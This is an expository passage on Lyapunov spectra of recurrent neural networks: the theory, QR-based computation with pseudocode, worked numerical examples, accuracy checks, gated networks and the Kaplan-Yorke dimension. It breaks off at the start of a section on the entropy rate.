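# Lyapunov spectra and attractor dimension as measurements of recurrent neural networks

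## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple computing units whose connections form loops, so the units' activity at one moment affects their activity at the next. Engineers use these networks to process sequences, and neuroscientists use them as simplified models of brain circuits. A recurrent network is also a dynamical system, because a fixed rule determines its next state from its current one. Mathematicians studied dynamical systems long before neural networks existed, often to understand planets or the weather, and much of their work also applies to recurrent networks.

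Recurrent networks, like other dynamical systems, have a Lyapunov spectrum, which is a list of the average rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. A network of N units has N such rates. The spectrum can be used to estimate the entropy rate, which measures how fast the dynamics amplify uncertainty, and the attractor dimension, which is the number of dimensions that the long-run activity occupies. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, computed what they believed to be the first complete spectra of a standard model of randomly connected neurons. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, derived equations for the spectrum of the same model in the limit of very many units.

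### State, trajectory and attractor

At any moment, each of a network's N units has a value, a number that represents how active it is. The list of all N values is the network's state. This list can be treated as a point in a space of N dimensions, and the path the point follows as the state changes is the network's trajectory. For three units, Engelken and colleagues suggest picturing the space as a bedroom, where the first unit's value gives the position along the bed, the second the position across it and the third the height above it. After a long time, the point may have visited every part of the room, or it may have stayed within a thin, crumpled layer or on a loop. The same possibilities exist for a thousand units, although that space can't be drawn.

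In discrete time, the rule that moves the point is x(n+1) = G(x(n)), where x(n) is the state at step n. In a typical machine-learning network, G multiplies the state by a matrix of connection weights, adds the weighted input and a constant, and applies a function such as tanh to each result. Tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Neuroscientists more often write the rule in continuous time, as a differential equation that gives the point's velocity at every position in the space. A computer then solves the equation approximately in many small steps.

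The rule that updates a recurrent network's state changes when its external input changes and stays fixed while the input is constant. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* could treat each phase of a task as a separate dynamical system because the inputs to its networks changed only at the boundaries between phases.

After an initial period called the transient, the network's state usually settles onto a limited set of states, called an attractor, and stays there. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin. A network may have several attractors, each with its own basin.

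### The Jacobian and the Lyapunov exponents

Suppose that an experimenter nudges the state very slightly and lets the network run on. What becomes of the nudge depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the update rule at the current state. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i at the next step per unit of change in unit j now. A tiny disturbance v(n), written as a list of N small numbers, therefore obeys

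v(n+1) = M(n) v(n),

where M(n) is the Jacobian at step n. The state moves, so the Jacobian changes too. After m steps the disturbance equals the product M(m) ⋯ M(2) M(1) applied to the original one.

Now take all tiny disturbances up to some fixed length together. They fill a small ball around the state. The Jacobians stretch the ball in some directions and squeeze it in others, which turns it into an ellipsoid with N axes. The Lyapunov exponents are the long-run exponential rates at which those axes lengthen or shorten:

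λᵢ = lim (t → ∞) (1/t) ln [ℓᵢ(t) / ℓᵢ(0)],

where ℓᵢ(t) is the length of the i-th longest axis after time t. The N exponents, sorted from largest to smallest, make up the Lyapunov spectrum. In practice a computer obtains them by evolving a set of disturbance vectors and regularly rescaling them and making them perpendicular again.

An exponent of 0.69 per step, which is ln 2, means that a disturbance doubles at every step on average, and −0.69 means that it halves. Some authors take logarithms to base 2 and so measure exponents in bits. *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series* (Wolf, Swift and colleagues, 1985) does this for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are a standard example of chaos. With the settings used in that paper, the system's largest exponent is 2.16 bits per second. If the starting state is known to one part in a million, or about 20 bits,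 the uncertainty spreads over the whole attractor after some 9 seconds (20 divided by 2.16).

Dynamics are chaotic if they stay bounded while the largest exponent is positive. Stretching separates nearby states, and folding keeps the motion bounded by bringing distant states close together again. The exponents measure the stretching but not the folding, because they describe disturbances too small for folding to affect.

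The limit in the definition exists under mild conditions, by Oseledets's theorem, and has the same value for all typical trajectories on one attractor. Clark adds that a smooth, reversible recoding of the state leaves the exponents unchanged, which matters for neural networks because the choice of variables is partly arbitrary. Neither result applies to a finite run. The ChaosBook chapter *Lyapunov exponents* warns that a simulation cannot establish whether the eventual attractor is periodic or chaotic, so a finite-time estimate may be badly wrong.

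### A network of one unit

The smallest example has one unit that feeds back on itself through a weight g:

x(n+1) = tanh(g x(n)).

The state of the one-unit network x → tanh(gx) is a single number, so its Jacobian is the ordinary derivative g(1 − tanh²(gx)). Its only Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of that derivative's absolute value.

When g = 0.5, every starting value shrinks towards 0, which is a fixed point, meaning a state that the rule maps to itself. The derivative there is 0.5, so the exponent is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 per step.

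When g = 2, zero is still a fixed point, but the derivative there is now 2, so a small displacement from zero doubles. A state that starts at 0.10 goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles near 0.96. The tanh curve is almost flat there, with a derivative of about 0.17 and an exponent of about −1.79. The stronger weight makes the network more stable because it drives the unit to a part of the curve where changes in its input have little effect on its output.

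A second run, started at 0.11, shows why the definition needs a long-run average. The gap between the two runs grows from 0.010 to 0.019, 0.032 and 0.037 while both pass through the steep part of the curve, then shrinks to 0.019, 0.004 and 0.0008. The growth rate over a limited number of steps is called a finite-time exponent. Over the first three steps it is positive, although the long-run exponent is clearly negative. A state placed exactly at 0 would stay there, and its long-run exponent would be ln 2, or about +0.69. This does not indicate chaos, because chaos is defined by typical trajectories on an attractor, and almost no trajectory stays at 0.

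At g = 1, the derivative at 0 is exactly 1 and the exponent is zero. The state still converges to 0, but more slowly than exponentially. No positive g makes this network chaotic, because tanh(gx) increases with x. The map therefore keeps states in their original order and cannot fold the state space, so each trajectory moves in one direction as it converges.

### Four kinds of attractor

Networks with more units can sustain more kinds of motion, and the signs of the Lyapunov exponents help distinguish these kinds. The usual classification for continuous-time systems has four categories.

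A fixed point is a single state at which the network stops. If it attracts its surroundings exponentially, all exponents are negative. They equal the real parts of the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there, as Venturi, in *Lyapunov exponents*, a set of university course notes, proves. (The Jacobian in this case is that of the velocity rather than of a time step.)

A closed orbit, or limit cycle, is a loop that the state travels round with a fixed period. Its largest exponent is zero and the rest are negative. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable model with a limit cycle, Venturi's program computed exponents of 0.0003 and −1.06.

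A torus is the surface of a ring, or its higher-dimensional counterpart. The state moves around it with two or more rhythms whose periods have no common multiple, so it never exactly repeats. The Lyapunov spectrum has one zero exponent for each rhythm, and the other exponents are negative.

A strange attractor is chaotic and has at least one positive exponent, at least one zero exponent and at least one negative exponent. For the Lorenz system with its standard parameters, Venturi obtained 0.901, 0.001 and −14.566, where the middle value is zero up to numerical error. The sum of the three is negative, so volumes in the state space shrink even though some distances grow, and the attractor has zero volume. Systems with more dimensions can have several positive exponents.

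The zero exponent in the last three cases belongs to the direction of motion. If a copy of the state runs a moment ahead on the same path, the gap between the two is the velocity multiplied by the time difference. On a bounded orbit that stays clear of fixed points, the velocity neither dies out nor grows without limit, so the gap widens and narrows but has no exponential trend. Venturi's proof shows that the velocity itself obeys the equation for tiny disturbances, and that the logarithm of its length, divided by the elapsed time, goes to zero.

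In discrete time, a periodic orbit need not have a zero exponent. With g = −2, the one-unit network settles into a two-step orbit, alternating between 0.96 and −0.96, and its only exponent is −1.79. The orbit consists of two separate points, so a copy of the network cannot be slightly ahead of the original on it.

The signs of the exponents alone can therefore mislead. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, studied networks whose units sit on a grid and respond only to their neighbours. They trained three copies, which differed only in their random starting weights, to maintain a picture of a green gecko. All three kept oscillating, although the picture looks still and researchers had commonly assumed that such networks settle at a fixed point. One copy oscillated within a region about 0.016 across and had a largest exponent of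 0.0, as a closed orbit should. The other two had largest exponents of −0.005 and −0.009, which would make them fixed points on the continuous-time list. A cycle that repeats exactly after a whole number of steps could explain the negative values, and so could a small error in the estimates. Plots of the trajectories and an analysis of their frequencies were needed to show that the networks were oscillating.

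### The random tanh network

Most of the theory concerns one model, which Engelken and colleagues write as

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the total input current to unit i, and tanh(xⱼ) is the firing rate of unit j, which is why neuroscientists call this a rate network. The term −xᵢ is the leak, which makes a unit's current decay to zero when the unit receives no input, and the time constant τ sets how quickly. The weight Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. In a random network, each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation g/√N, where g is the coupling strength, and the weights then stay fixed. Dividing by √N keeps the summed input to a unit about the same size however large the network is.

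Clark works with a version in discrete time,

x(n+1) = (1 − δ) x(n) + δ J tanh(x(n)),

where δ is the time step as a fraction of τ. Small steps approximate the continuous network, and at δ = 1 the leak drops out. The Jacobian is

M(n) = (1 − δ) I + δ J D(n),

in which I is the identity matrix and D(n) is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of tanh at each unit's current value. The slope of unit j multiplies the whole of column j, so a unit far out on the flat part of the curve transmits almost none of a disturbance to the others. With a single unit, J = g and δ = 1, the rule reads x → g tanh(x). It is the earlier one-unit map written for currents instead of rates, and its exponents are the same.

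When all units are silent, the slope of tanh is 1 for every unit, so whether a small disturbance grows or decays depends on the leak and J. The eigenvalues of a large random J fill a disk of radius g around zero. If g is below 1, the leak makes all small disturbances decay, and the silent state is a stable fixed point. If g is above 1, some disturbances grow until the flattening of tanh limits them. This growth led to a new fixed point in the one-unit network, but in a large random network many growing patterns interact through the nonlinearity and produce chaos. The threshold at g = 1 is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many units.

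### Training, the readout and the question of function

Training changes the random weights so that the network performs a task. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how each weight affects an error, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* instead started with a chaotic random network, with g = 1.5 and a time constant of half a second, and used a least-squares method to adjust its recurrent weights until each unit reproduced the recorded activity of one neuron.

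A recurrent network's output comes from a readout, a weighted sum of the units' activities, often with a constant added. In reservoir computing, training changes only the readout weights. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) explains that the recurrent weights stay fixed, which saves a good deal of computation. Training therefore leaves the Lyapunov exponents of the recurrent part unchanged, unless the output returns to the network as its next input, which makes the trained weights part of the loop. A readout with a few outputs is also unaffected by most directions in the state space. Two states that differ only in those directions give the same output at that moment, whether the exponents imply that the difference will grow or shrink.

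Lyapunov exponents describe the motion of a network's state, which is distinct from the network's function, the relation between its input and its readout. Motion and function seem to be linked in some cases. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks that learn the same task end up with widely different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. That evidence comes from fairly simple tasks, such as storing a few bits or making a context-dependent decision. In contrast, the three gecko networks all held the picture but had different attractors, probably because training penalised errors in only a few of the 16 values at each grid cell and left the others free to vary.

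*Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022) reports that some features of the Lyapunov spectrum correlate with how well a network performs, but which features do so depends on the task and is hard to know in advance. ChaosBook doubts that Lyapunov exponents help to predict anything of physical significance beyond diagnosing chaos, though it calls this a minority position. It is therefore unclear how much the exponents, or a dimension computed from them, can reveal about the function that a network performs.

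## Computing the Lyapunov spectrum of a network

Lyapunov exponents are defined by how the dynamics stretch a ball of tiny disturbances over an infinitely long time. A computer can follow the disturbances for only a finite number of steps, and double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits. Most researchers work within these limits by using a procedure from Benettin and colleagues, which *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008) calls the "standard method". It requires the update rule and its Jacobian, and anyone simulating a recurrent network already has the update rule and can derive the Jacobian from it.

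### Why multiplying the Jacobians fails

Computing the spectrum directly from the definition fails on long trajectories. This method multiplies all the Jacobians along the trajectory, finds the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes from the product, and divides the logarithms of those lengths by the number of steps. The entries of the product grow or shrink exponentially, so they eventually leave the range of numbers the computer can store. Well before that, the columns of the product turn towards a single direction, because almost every disturbance has some component along the fastest-growing direction and this component outgrows the rest.

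The second and later exponents depend on small differences between the columns, which rounding errors erase. Engelken and colleagues describe this loss using the condition number, the ratio of the longest axis to the shortest, which grows exponentially with time. A number format with a wider range would prevent the overflow but would not restore the lost differences.

### The QR algorithm

The standard method avoids both problems by making the disturbance vectors perpendicular again before they line up. It uses the QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a product QR. The columns of Q have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The first diagonal entry of R is the length of the original first column. Each later diagonal entry is the length of what remains of the corresponding original column after removing its components along the earlier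 columns of Q.

The product of the first k diagonal entries is the k-dimensional volume that the first k columns span. In the long run, lengths grow at the rate λ₁, areas at λ₁ + λ₂, and volumes at λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃, so each diagonal entry gives one more exponent.

The calculation first runs the network until its state has reached the attractor. It then carries a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of Q, along the trajectory by multiplying them by each Jacobian. After every step, or every few steps, a QR decomposition replaces the distorted vectors with perpendicular ones and stores the stretching in R. Nothing is lost in the replacement, because

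M(T) ⋯ M(2) M(1) Q(0) = Q(T) R(T) ⋯ R(2) R(1),

and the diagonal of a product of such triangular matrices is the product of their diagonals. Adding up the logarithms of the diagonal entries replaces the multiplication that would have overflowed.

In pseudocode, for the m largest exponents of a network with N units:

```
x ← random starting state
repeat x ← G(x) until the transient is over
Q ← random N × m matrix with perpendicular unit columns
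S[1..m] ← 0
for n = 1 to W + T:
    Q ← M(x) Q                  # Jacobian at the current state
    x ← G(x)
    if n is a multiple of w:
        Q, R ← QR(Q)
        if n > W:  S[i] ← S[i] + ln |R[i,i]|   for i = 1..m
λ[i] ← S[i] / (T Δt)            # W and T are multiples of w
```

The first W steps are a second warm-up, which gives the vectors time to rotate from their random initial directions towards those that the dynamics favour. Engelken and colleagues note that, under general conditions, any random starting set converges exponentially to the same set. The absolute value is needed because many software libraries return an R with some negative diagonal entries.

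When m = N, each step multiplies two N × N matrices, which takes about 2N³ arithmetic operations, and a QR decomposition takes a similar number. Engelken and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 units for 10,000 time constants in steps of a hundredth of a time constant, so the matrix products alone took roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations over a million steps. They applied QR only once per time constant, which added perhaps one or two per cent to that total.

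*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) reports that QR decomposition took the most compute of any part of the calculation, and estimates that doing it every w steps makes the whole run about w times faster. This can only hold for small w, because once the decompositions are rare, the matrix products take most of the time, and they also scale as N³.

Computing only the largest m exponents takes fewer operations because the first m columns evolve independently of the others. The products then take on the order of N²m operations and the decompositions Nm². The largest exponent alone takes on the order of N² operations per step, about as many as running the network. For one model with 4,000 units, Engelken and colleagues computed only the top 200 exponents, which reduces the operations for the products twentyfold.

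Computing even a few exponents can take a long time when there are many parameter settings. *Harnessing omnipresent oscillator networks as computational resource* (2025) computed only the three largest exponents of a reservoir network. The estimates took 5 to 12 times the length of the training run to converge, and one scan of the parameters took about a week on a single processor.

### An example with two Jacobians

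Suppose that the Jacobian of a two-unit network alternates between

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

The discrete-time rule from the previous section gives these matrices when δ = 0.5, each unit excites the other with weight 4, and the units alternate, with one on the flat part of the tanh curve while the other is at the curve's steepest point. An input that pushed the units back and forth could come close to producing this alternation.

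Each matrix has only the eigenvalue 0.5. If the network applied only A or only B, every disturbance would eventually halve at each step. But when the two alternate, A passes a disturbance from unit 2 to unit 1 and doubles it, and B passes it back and doubles it again.

The algorithm starts with Q equal to the identity matrix. Applying A gives A, which has a zero below the diagonal, so Q stays the same and both diagonal entries of R are 0.5. Applying B then gives the columns (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). The first has length √4.25 ≈ 2.06. The two columns span an area of 0.25, the determinant of B, so the part of the second column perpendicular to the first has length 0.25/2.06 ≈ 0.12. The new first column of Q is (0.24, 0.97). A maps it to (2.06, 0.49), which has length 2.12, and the numbers hardly change after that.

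| Step | Jacobian | R₁₁ | R₂₂ | ln R₁₁ | ln R₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 2 | B | 2.062 | 0.121 | 0.723 | −2.110 |
| 3 | A | 2.118 | 0.118 | 0.750 | −2.137 |
| 4 | B | 2.118 | 0.118 | 0.750 | −2.137 |

The exponents are about +0.75 and −2.14 per step. This case is small enough to compute them exactly for comparison. The product BA is [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]], with eigenvalues 4.486 and 0.0139, and half the logarithm of each gives 0.7505 and −2.1368. Their sum is ln 0.25 ≈ −1.386, the logarithm of the determinant that A and B share.

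Direct multiplication also fails quickly in this example. After two steps, the two columns of the product BA are less than one degree apart, and after four steps the angle is about 0.0025 degrees. The ratio of the ellipsoid's axes grows about 18-fold per step and reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ after 13 steps, which is more than double precision can resolve. The second exponent can then no longer be computed from the product, although the product's entries would not overflow for another 900 steps or so.

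### Checking the result

The sum of all N exponents must equal the long-run average of ln |det M|. For the random tanh network in continuous time, this sum is known without computing any determinants. Engelken and colleagues removed each unit's connection to itself, so the diagonal of the Jacobian contains only the leak and the exponents must average −1/τ. With a finite time step Δt, measured in units of τ, they derive that the average is approximately ln(1 − Δt)/Δt, which is −1.005 for a step of 0.01 and −1.054 for 0.1.

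This check is good at catching rounding errors, but it can't show that the individual exponents have converged. In the two-matrix example, the sum is exactly −1.386 from the first step, when both estimates are still wrong. The check also requires the complete spectrum.

Another check uses the zero exponent that a continuous-time network has when its input is constant and it is not at a fixed point. The computed value's distance from zero roughly measures the error in nearby exponents. Engelken and colleagues confirmed that their computed value approached zero as they shortened the time step.

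Comparing the sum of the exponents with the determinants of the Jacobians does not reveal a mistake in the Jacobian formula, because both are computed from the same matrices. Such a mistake would usually shift the zero exponent, since the direction of motion is neutral only under the true Jacobian, but networks in discrete time or with varying input generally have no zero exponent. A test that also works for these networks is to run a second copy from a slightly displaced state, with the same input, and measure how fast the two states separate. Engelken and colleagues did this for tanh and threshold-linear networks, and the growth rate of the separation matched the largest exponent from the QR method.

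The displacement must stay small. If the largest exponent is 0.1 per time constant, a displacement of 10⁻⁸ grows to order one in about 180 time constants, then stops growing because the attractor is bounded. The experimenter therefore shrinks the displacement back at regular intervals or stops early. For large random networks, the experimenter can also compare the largest exponent with the value from dynamic mean-field theory, which treats the input to each unit as a random signal with self-consistent statistics.

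Convergence over time needs a separate check. Without a warm-up, the two-matrix calculation estimates the first exponent after T steps as about 0.7505 − 1.47/T, or 0.736 after 100 steps. The error comes entirely from the first few steps and shrinks only in proportion to 1/T. A plot of the running estimate shows whether the values have settled. Engelken and colleagues drew such plots for ten random networks at several settings.

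It helps to vary the random seeds for the starting state, the starting Q and the weights separately. A new starting state should give the same spectrum if it leads to the same attractor, and so should a new starting Q. New random weights may give a different spectrum because they define a different network. Engelken and colleagues saw this variation and expect it to disappear for very large N. Simulating for longer reduces the noise in one network's exponents but not the differences between networks.

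The remaining setting is w, the number of steps between QR decompositions. The condition number grows roughly as exp[(λ₁ − λₘ)t], where t is the time since the last decomposition, so the interval should be at most ln κ/(λ₁ − λₘ) to keep the condition number below an acceptable value κ. In the two-matrix example, κ = 10⁸ allows six steps. A short trial run with frequent decompositions gives a first estimate of λ₁ − λₘ, which can be used to choose the interval for the long run.

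If the interval t between decompositions is too long, the end of the spectrum flattens. Rounding errors are about 10⁻¹⁶ of the longest vector, so the diagonal entries of R cannot be much smaller than that, and the measured exponents cannot lie much more than 36/t below λ₁. With 20 steps between decompositions, the second exponent of the example would be near −1 instead of −2.14, and the sum would be far from ln 0.25. Vogt and colleagues saw this kind of false plateau in a trained network, but the first half of the spectrum was nearly identical for every interval they tried. Engelken and colleagues found that an interval of one time constant was sufficient at g = 10, with errors in the entropy rate and attractor dimension orders of magnitude smaller than the differences between random networks.

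Engelken and colleagues list eight controls in their 2020 preprint, including spot checks with higher-precision arithmetic. They also warn that strong coupling needs a smaller time step, because the Jacobian then changes faster than the state does. The step size also alters the dynamics themselves, which is a separate matter for the random network. The 2023 journal version keeps the controls in an appendix, moves the description of the algorithm to the supplement, and corrects the preprint's formula for the condition number, which omitted the time between decompositions. The preprint's advice on choosing that interval was already consistent with the corrected formula, so the error probably did not affect the results.

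The preprint's discussion states that the entropy rate and the attractor dimension level off as g increases. For the journal version, the group simulated networks of 2,000 and 3,000 units at much larger g, with a relative error tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, and found that both quantities peak and then fall. The peak stayed in place as N increased, which is good evidence that it is not an artefact of small networks. The journal version's discussion still states the older conclusion that both level off.

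### Trained and gated networks

A trained network usually processes input, and its Jacobian depends on the input as well as the state. The algorithm can follow the network along one long input sequence, but many datasets consist of short ones. Vogt and colleagues ran their networks on 10 test sequences for 100 steps each, computed a spectrum for each in parallel and averaged the spectra. Exponents computed with input measure how fast small disturbances to the state grow or shrink when the input sequence is unchanged.

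Calculating the spectrum took much less time than training. For a network that predicted the next character in *War and Peace*, it took about as long as one pass through the training data, whereas training took 26 passes on average. Across the two tasks studied, the calculation took about 4% as long as training. This speed depends on having an explicit formula for the Jacobian.

Averaging over sequences reduces random variation, but it does not remove an error that every sequence shares. Vogt and colleagues' basic procedure starts each sequence with all hidden values at zero and Q equal to the identity. In the two-matrix example, this kind of start left an error of 0.015 after 100 steps. An error of that size would matter when comparing networks whose largest exponents are all close to zero. They also tested warm-ups of 100 and 250 steps, which removed most of the large early changes.

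Choosing what to include in the state is harder. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), each unit has a cell value that can store information for a long time and a hidden value that it sends to other units. Gates, which take values between 0 and 1, control how much of the old cell value the unit keeps, how much new material it adds, and how much it releases into the hidden value. The next step depends on both the previous cell values and the previous hidden values, so a network of N units has a state of 2N numbers and a spectrum of 2N exponents. Engelken and colleagues count the state this way and divide the attractor dimension by 2N when they report it as a fraction.

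Vogt and colleagues computed only N exponents, for the hidden values, and acknowledge that the gating variables could add another N. But the gates have no memory, since the input and the previous hidden values determine them. The half of the state they left out is the cell values. The Jacobian in their appendix treats the previous cell value as a constant, so it ignores any disturbance stored there.

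For example, if a single unit has no recurrent weights and its gate keeps 90% of the cell value at each step, a disturbance to the cell decays with exponent ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 per step. The hidden value has no direct effect on its own next value, so the reduced Jacobian is zero and its exponent is minus infinity. The N numbers from the reduced calculation may still correlate with performance, which is how the paper uses them, but they are not in general a subset of the network's 2N exponents.

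The omission could be largest where LSTMs are most useful. When Engelken and colleagues raised the constant that holds these gates open, the first half of the 2N exponents moved towards zero and slowly changing activity appeared. The omission doesn't affect gated recurrent units, a simpler design, because they have only hidden values.

The state of a stack of recurrent layers includes the hidden values of every layer. Vogt and colleagues note that the Jacobian has blocks of zeros because upper layers do not feed back to lower ones. The exponents of the stack are therefore those of the separate layers, each with the layer below as its input. Finding them layer by layer takes less computation than decomposing one large matrix.

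A rectified linear unit (ReLU) has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs, with a kink at zero where the slope is undefined. A typical trajectory almost never lands exactly on a kink, so the algorithm works as usual. An exception is a network without constant input that rests with all units at zero, where no Jacobian exists. Near a kink, the Jacobian is accurate only for disturbances too small to cross it, so the two-copy check is worth repeating with several gap sizes.

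Silent units cause a different problem in discrete-time networks without a leak, because each unit whose slope is 0 gives the Jacobian a column of zeros. Engelken and colleagues derived the full spectrum of a large random network with the hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. If a fraction p of the network's N units is unsaturated on average, only pN exponents are finite and the rest are minus infinity.

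A computer may return rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁷ in place of the zeros in R, and their logarithms give meaningless finite exponents near −39 per step. The determinant is also zero, so the sum check no longer applies. With a leak, a disturbance to a silent unit decays at the leak rate, and the infinite exponents disappear.

### Computing the exponents in parallel

The QR algorithm must process time steps in order, because each decomposition uses the Q from the one before. Matrix multiplications alone could run in parallel. With eight Jacobians, a computer can multiply four neighbouring pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, which takes three rounds instead of seven successive multiplications. A parallel prefix scan computes all the intermediate products in a similar way, in a number of rounds proportional to log T. Rescaling the vectors at each step prevents this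 parallel computation, since the right scale depends on the result of the previous step.

*Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation* (Heinsen and Kozachkov, 2025) avoids the rescaling by storing the logarithm of each number's absolute value together with its sign. This pair forms a complex number whose exponential is the original value. Two 32-bit numbers can then represent magnitudes up to about exp(10³⁸), compared with about 10³⁸ for one ordinary 32-bit number.

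Tests of the format used chains of up to a million random matrices, with sizes from 8 × 8 to 1024 × 1024. Every chain computed in the new format finished, while every chain in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic failed early. A matrix product in the new format took about twice as long as usual.

A wider range of magnitudes is enough to compute the largest exponent, which needs only one vector. The full spectrum needs several, and these can still line up with one another. During the scan, Heinsen and Kozachkov check how closely any two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they replace the whole set with perpendicular vectors that span the same space. After the scan, the computer makes the set at every time step perpendicular in parallel, applies each Jacobian to the set from the step before, and performs a second round of QR decompositions. The exponents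 are the averages of the logarithms from that second round.

The method gave accurate estimates on dynamical systems from fields such as astrophysics, climatology and biochemistry, and on a single graphics processor it ran orders of magnitude faster than the sequential method. The speedup began to level off at about 100,000 steps, when the QR decompositions filled the processor's capacity.

Large recurrent networks would be a harder test because the method stores a matrix of disturbance vectors for every time step. For 1,000 units and 100,000 steps, these matrices would occupy about 800 gigabytes in the new format. The method also performs at least two decompositions per step, whereas Engelken and colleagues needed one per hundred steps. For networks of that size, running the sequential algorithm on many input sequences or starting states at once may be more practical, although each run needs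 its own warm-up.

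## From exponents to entropy rate and attractor dimension

Researchers usually reduce a network's Lyapunov spectrum to two numbers. The sum of the positive exponents estimates the entropy rate, and the number of leading exponents that sum to zero estimates the attractor dimension. Both are easy to calculate, but it is harder to say when they are exact. A theorem gives a condition under which the entropy estimate is exact, while the dimension estimate relies on a conjecture that mathematicians have proved in some cases and refuted in others.

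### Volume growth and the Kaplan-Yorke formula

After a time t, the dynamics have turned a ball of tiny disturbances of radius one into an ellipsoid whose i-th longest axis has a length ℓᵢ of roughly exp(λᵢt). Any k of the axes span a k-dimensional box, and the volume of the box is the product of their lengths. Wang and Dai (2026), in *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I*, collect all these volumes in one determinant:

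det(I + q PᵀP) = (1 + qℓ₁²)(1 + qℓ₂²) ⋯ (1 + qℓ_N²),

where P is the product of the Jacobians up to time t and q is an arbitrary number. When the right-hand side is multiplied out, the coefficient of qᵏ is the sum of the squared volumes of all the k-dimensional boxes. The largest box has the k longest axes as its sides, so its volume grows as exp[(λ₁ + ⋯ + λₖ)t]. The number of boxes stays fixed, so the largest one eventually dominates the sum. A randomly oriented k-dimensional patch of disturbances almost always has some component along that box, and its volume therefore grows at the same rate.

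Write S(k) for the sum λ₁ + ⋯ + λₖ. In a chaotic network with a leak, S(k) is positive for small k and negative for k = N. Let j be the largest k for which S(k) is not negative. Volumes of j dimensions then grow or hold steady, and volumes of j + 1 dimensions shrink to nothing. The dynamics map the attractor onto itself, so its own dimension should be the one at which growth and contraction balance. Drawing a straight line between S(j) and S(j + 1) and finding where it crosses zero gives the Kaplan-Yorke dimension:

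D = j + S(j) / |λⱼ₊₁|.

A counting argument leads to the same formula as the straight line. Let n(ε) be the number of small cubes of side ε needed to cover the attractor. After a time t, the dynamics have turned each cube into a slab with sides of length ε exp(λᵢt). The slabs still cover the attractor, and they can be covered in turn by smaller cubes of side ε exp(λⱼ₊₁t). A slab is no thicker than one of these cubes in direction j + 1 and all later directions, so only the first j directions need more than one cube. Each slab therefore takes about exp[(S(j) − jλⱼ₊₁)t] cubes. For a set of dimension D, n(ε) is proportional to ε⁻ᴰ, so the count grows by a factor of exp(−Dλⱼ₊₁t). Setting the two exponents equal gives the Kaplan-Yorke formula.

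This argument assumes that every cube stretches at the long-run average rates and that different slabs do not share small cubes.

### Two worked spectra

Take a network of six units with the exponents 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.5 and −1 per time constant.

| k | λₖ | S(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.3 |

The last sum that is not negative is S(4) = 0.2, so the attractor dimension is 4 + 0.2/0.5 = 4.4. The estimated entropy rate is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 per time constant. The zero exponent adds one to the dimension and nothing to the entropy rate. Lowering the last exponent from −1 to −100 would change neither number. If the fifth exponent were −0.25 instead of −0.5, the dimension would rise to 4.8 and the entropy rate would stay at 0.4.

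The sum of exponents stops at j because, of the cube sizes that could be used to cover the attractor, side ε exp(λⱼ₊₁t) always needs the fewest cubes and so gives the tightest estimate of the dimension. Here the fifth exponent sets that side. Cubes with a side set by the fourth exponent, −0.2, would also cover the attractor but give a dimension of 3 + 0.4/0.2 = 5, and cubes set by the sixth would give 5 − 0.3/1 = 4.7.

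Sprott (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, obtained 0.90563, 0 and −14.57219 for the three exponents of the Lorenz system at the standard parameters. Volumes in this system shrink at a constant rate, so the exponents must sum to −(10 + 1 + 8/3) ≈ −13.667, and they do. The dimension is 2 + 0.906/14.57 ≈ 2.06. The entropy rate is about 0.906 nats per time unit, or 1.31 bits, since one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Forecasting the system one time unit further ahead therefore takes about 1.31 more bits of information about its starting state.

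Sprott points out that Wolf and colleagues used different parameters to get the larger value of 2.16 bits per second they published in 1985. With those parameters the volume rate is −21 nats, or −30.3 bits, per second, so the third exponent must be about −32.5 bits per second and the dimension about 2.07. Changing the unit of time or the base of the logarithm multiplies all the exponents by the same factor, so it changes the entropy rate but not the dimension.

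The formula also covers attractors that are not chaotic. If all exponents are negative, the dimension is 0 by convention, which is right for a fixed point. A limit cycle gets dimension 1, and a torus gets one dimension for each of its rhythms. However, the dimension jumps at λ₁ = 0. Venturi's estimate of 0.0003 for the Van der Pol oscillator's largest exponent gives a dimension of 1.0003, but an equally small error in the other direction would have given 0. The two gecko networks with slightly negative exponents would also get dimension 0, although they oscillate.

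### The entropy rate

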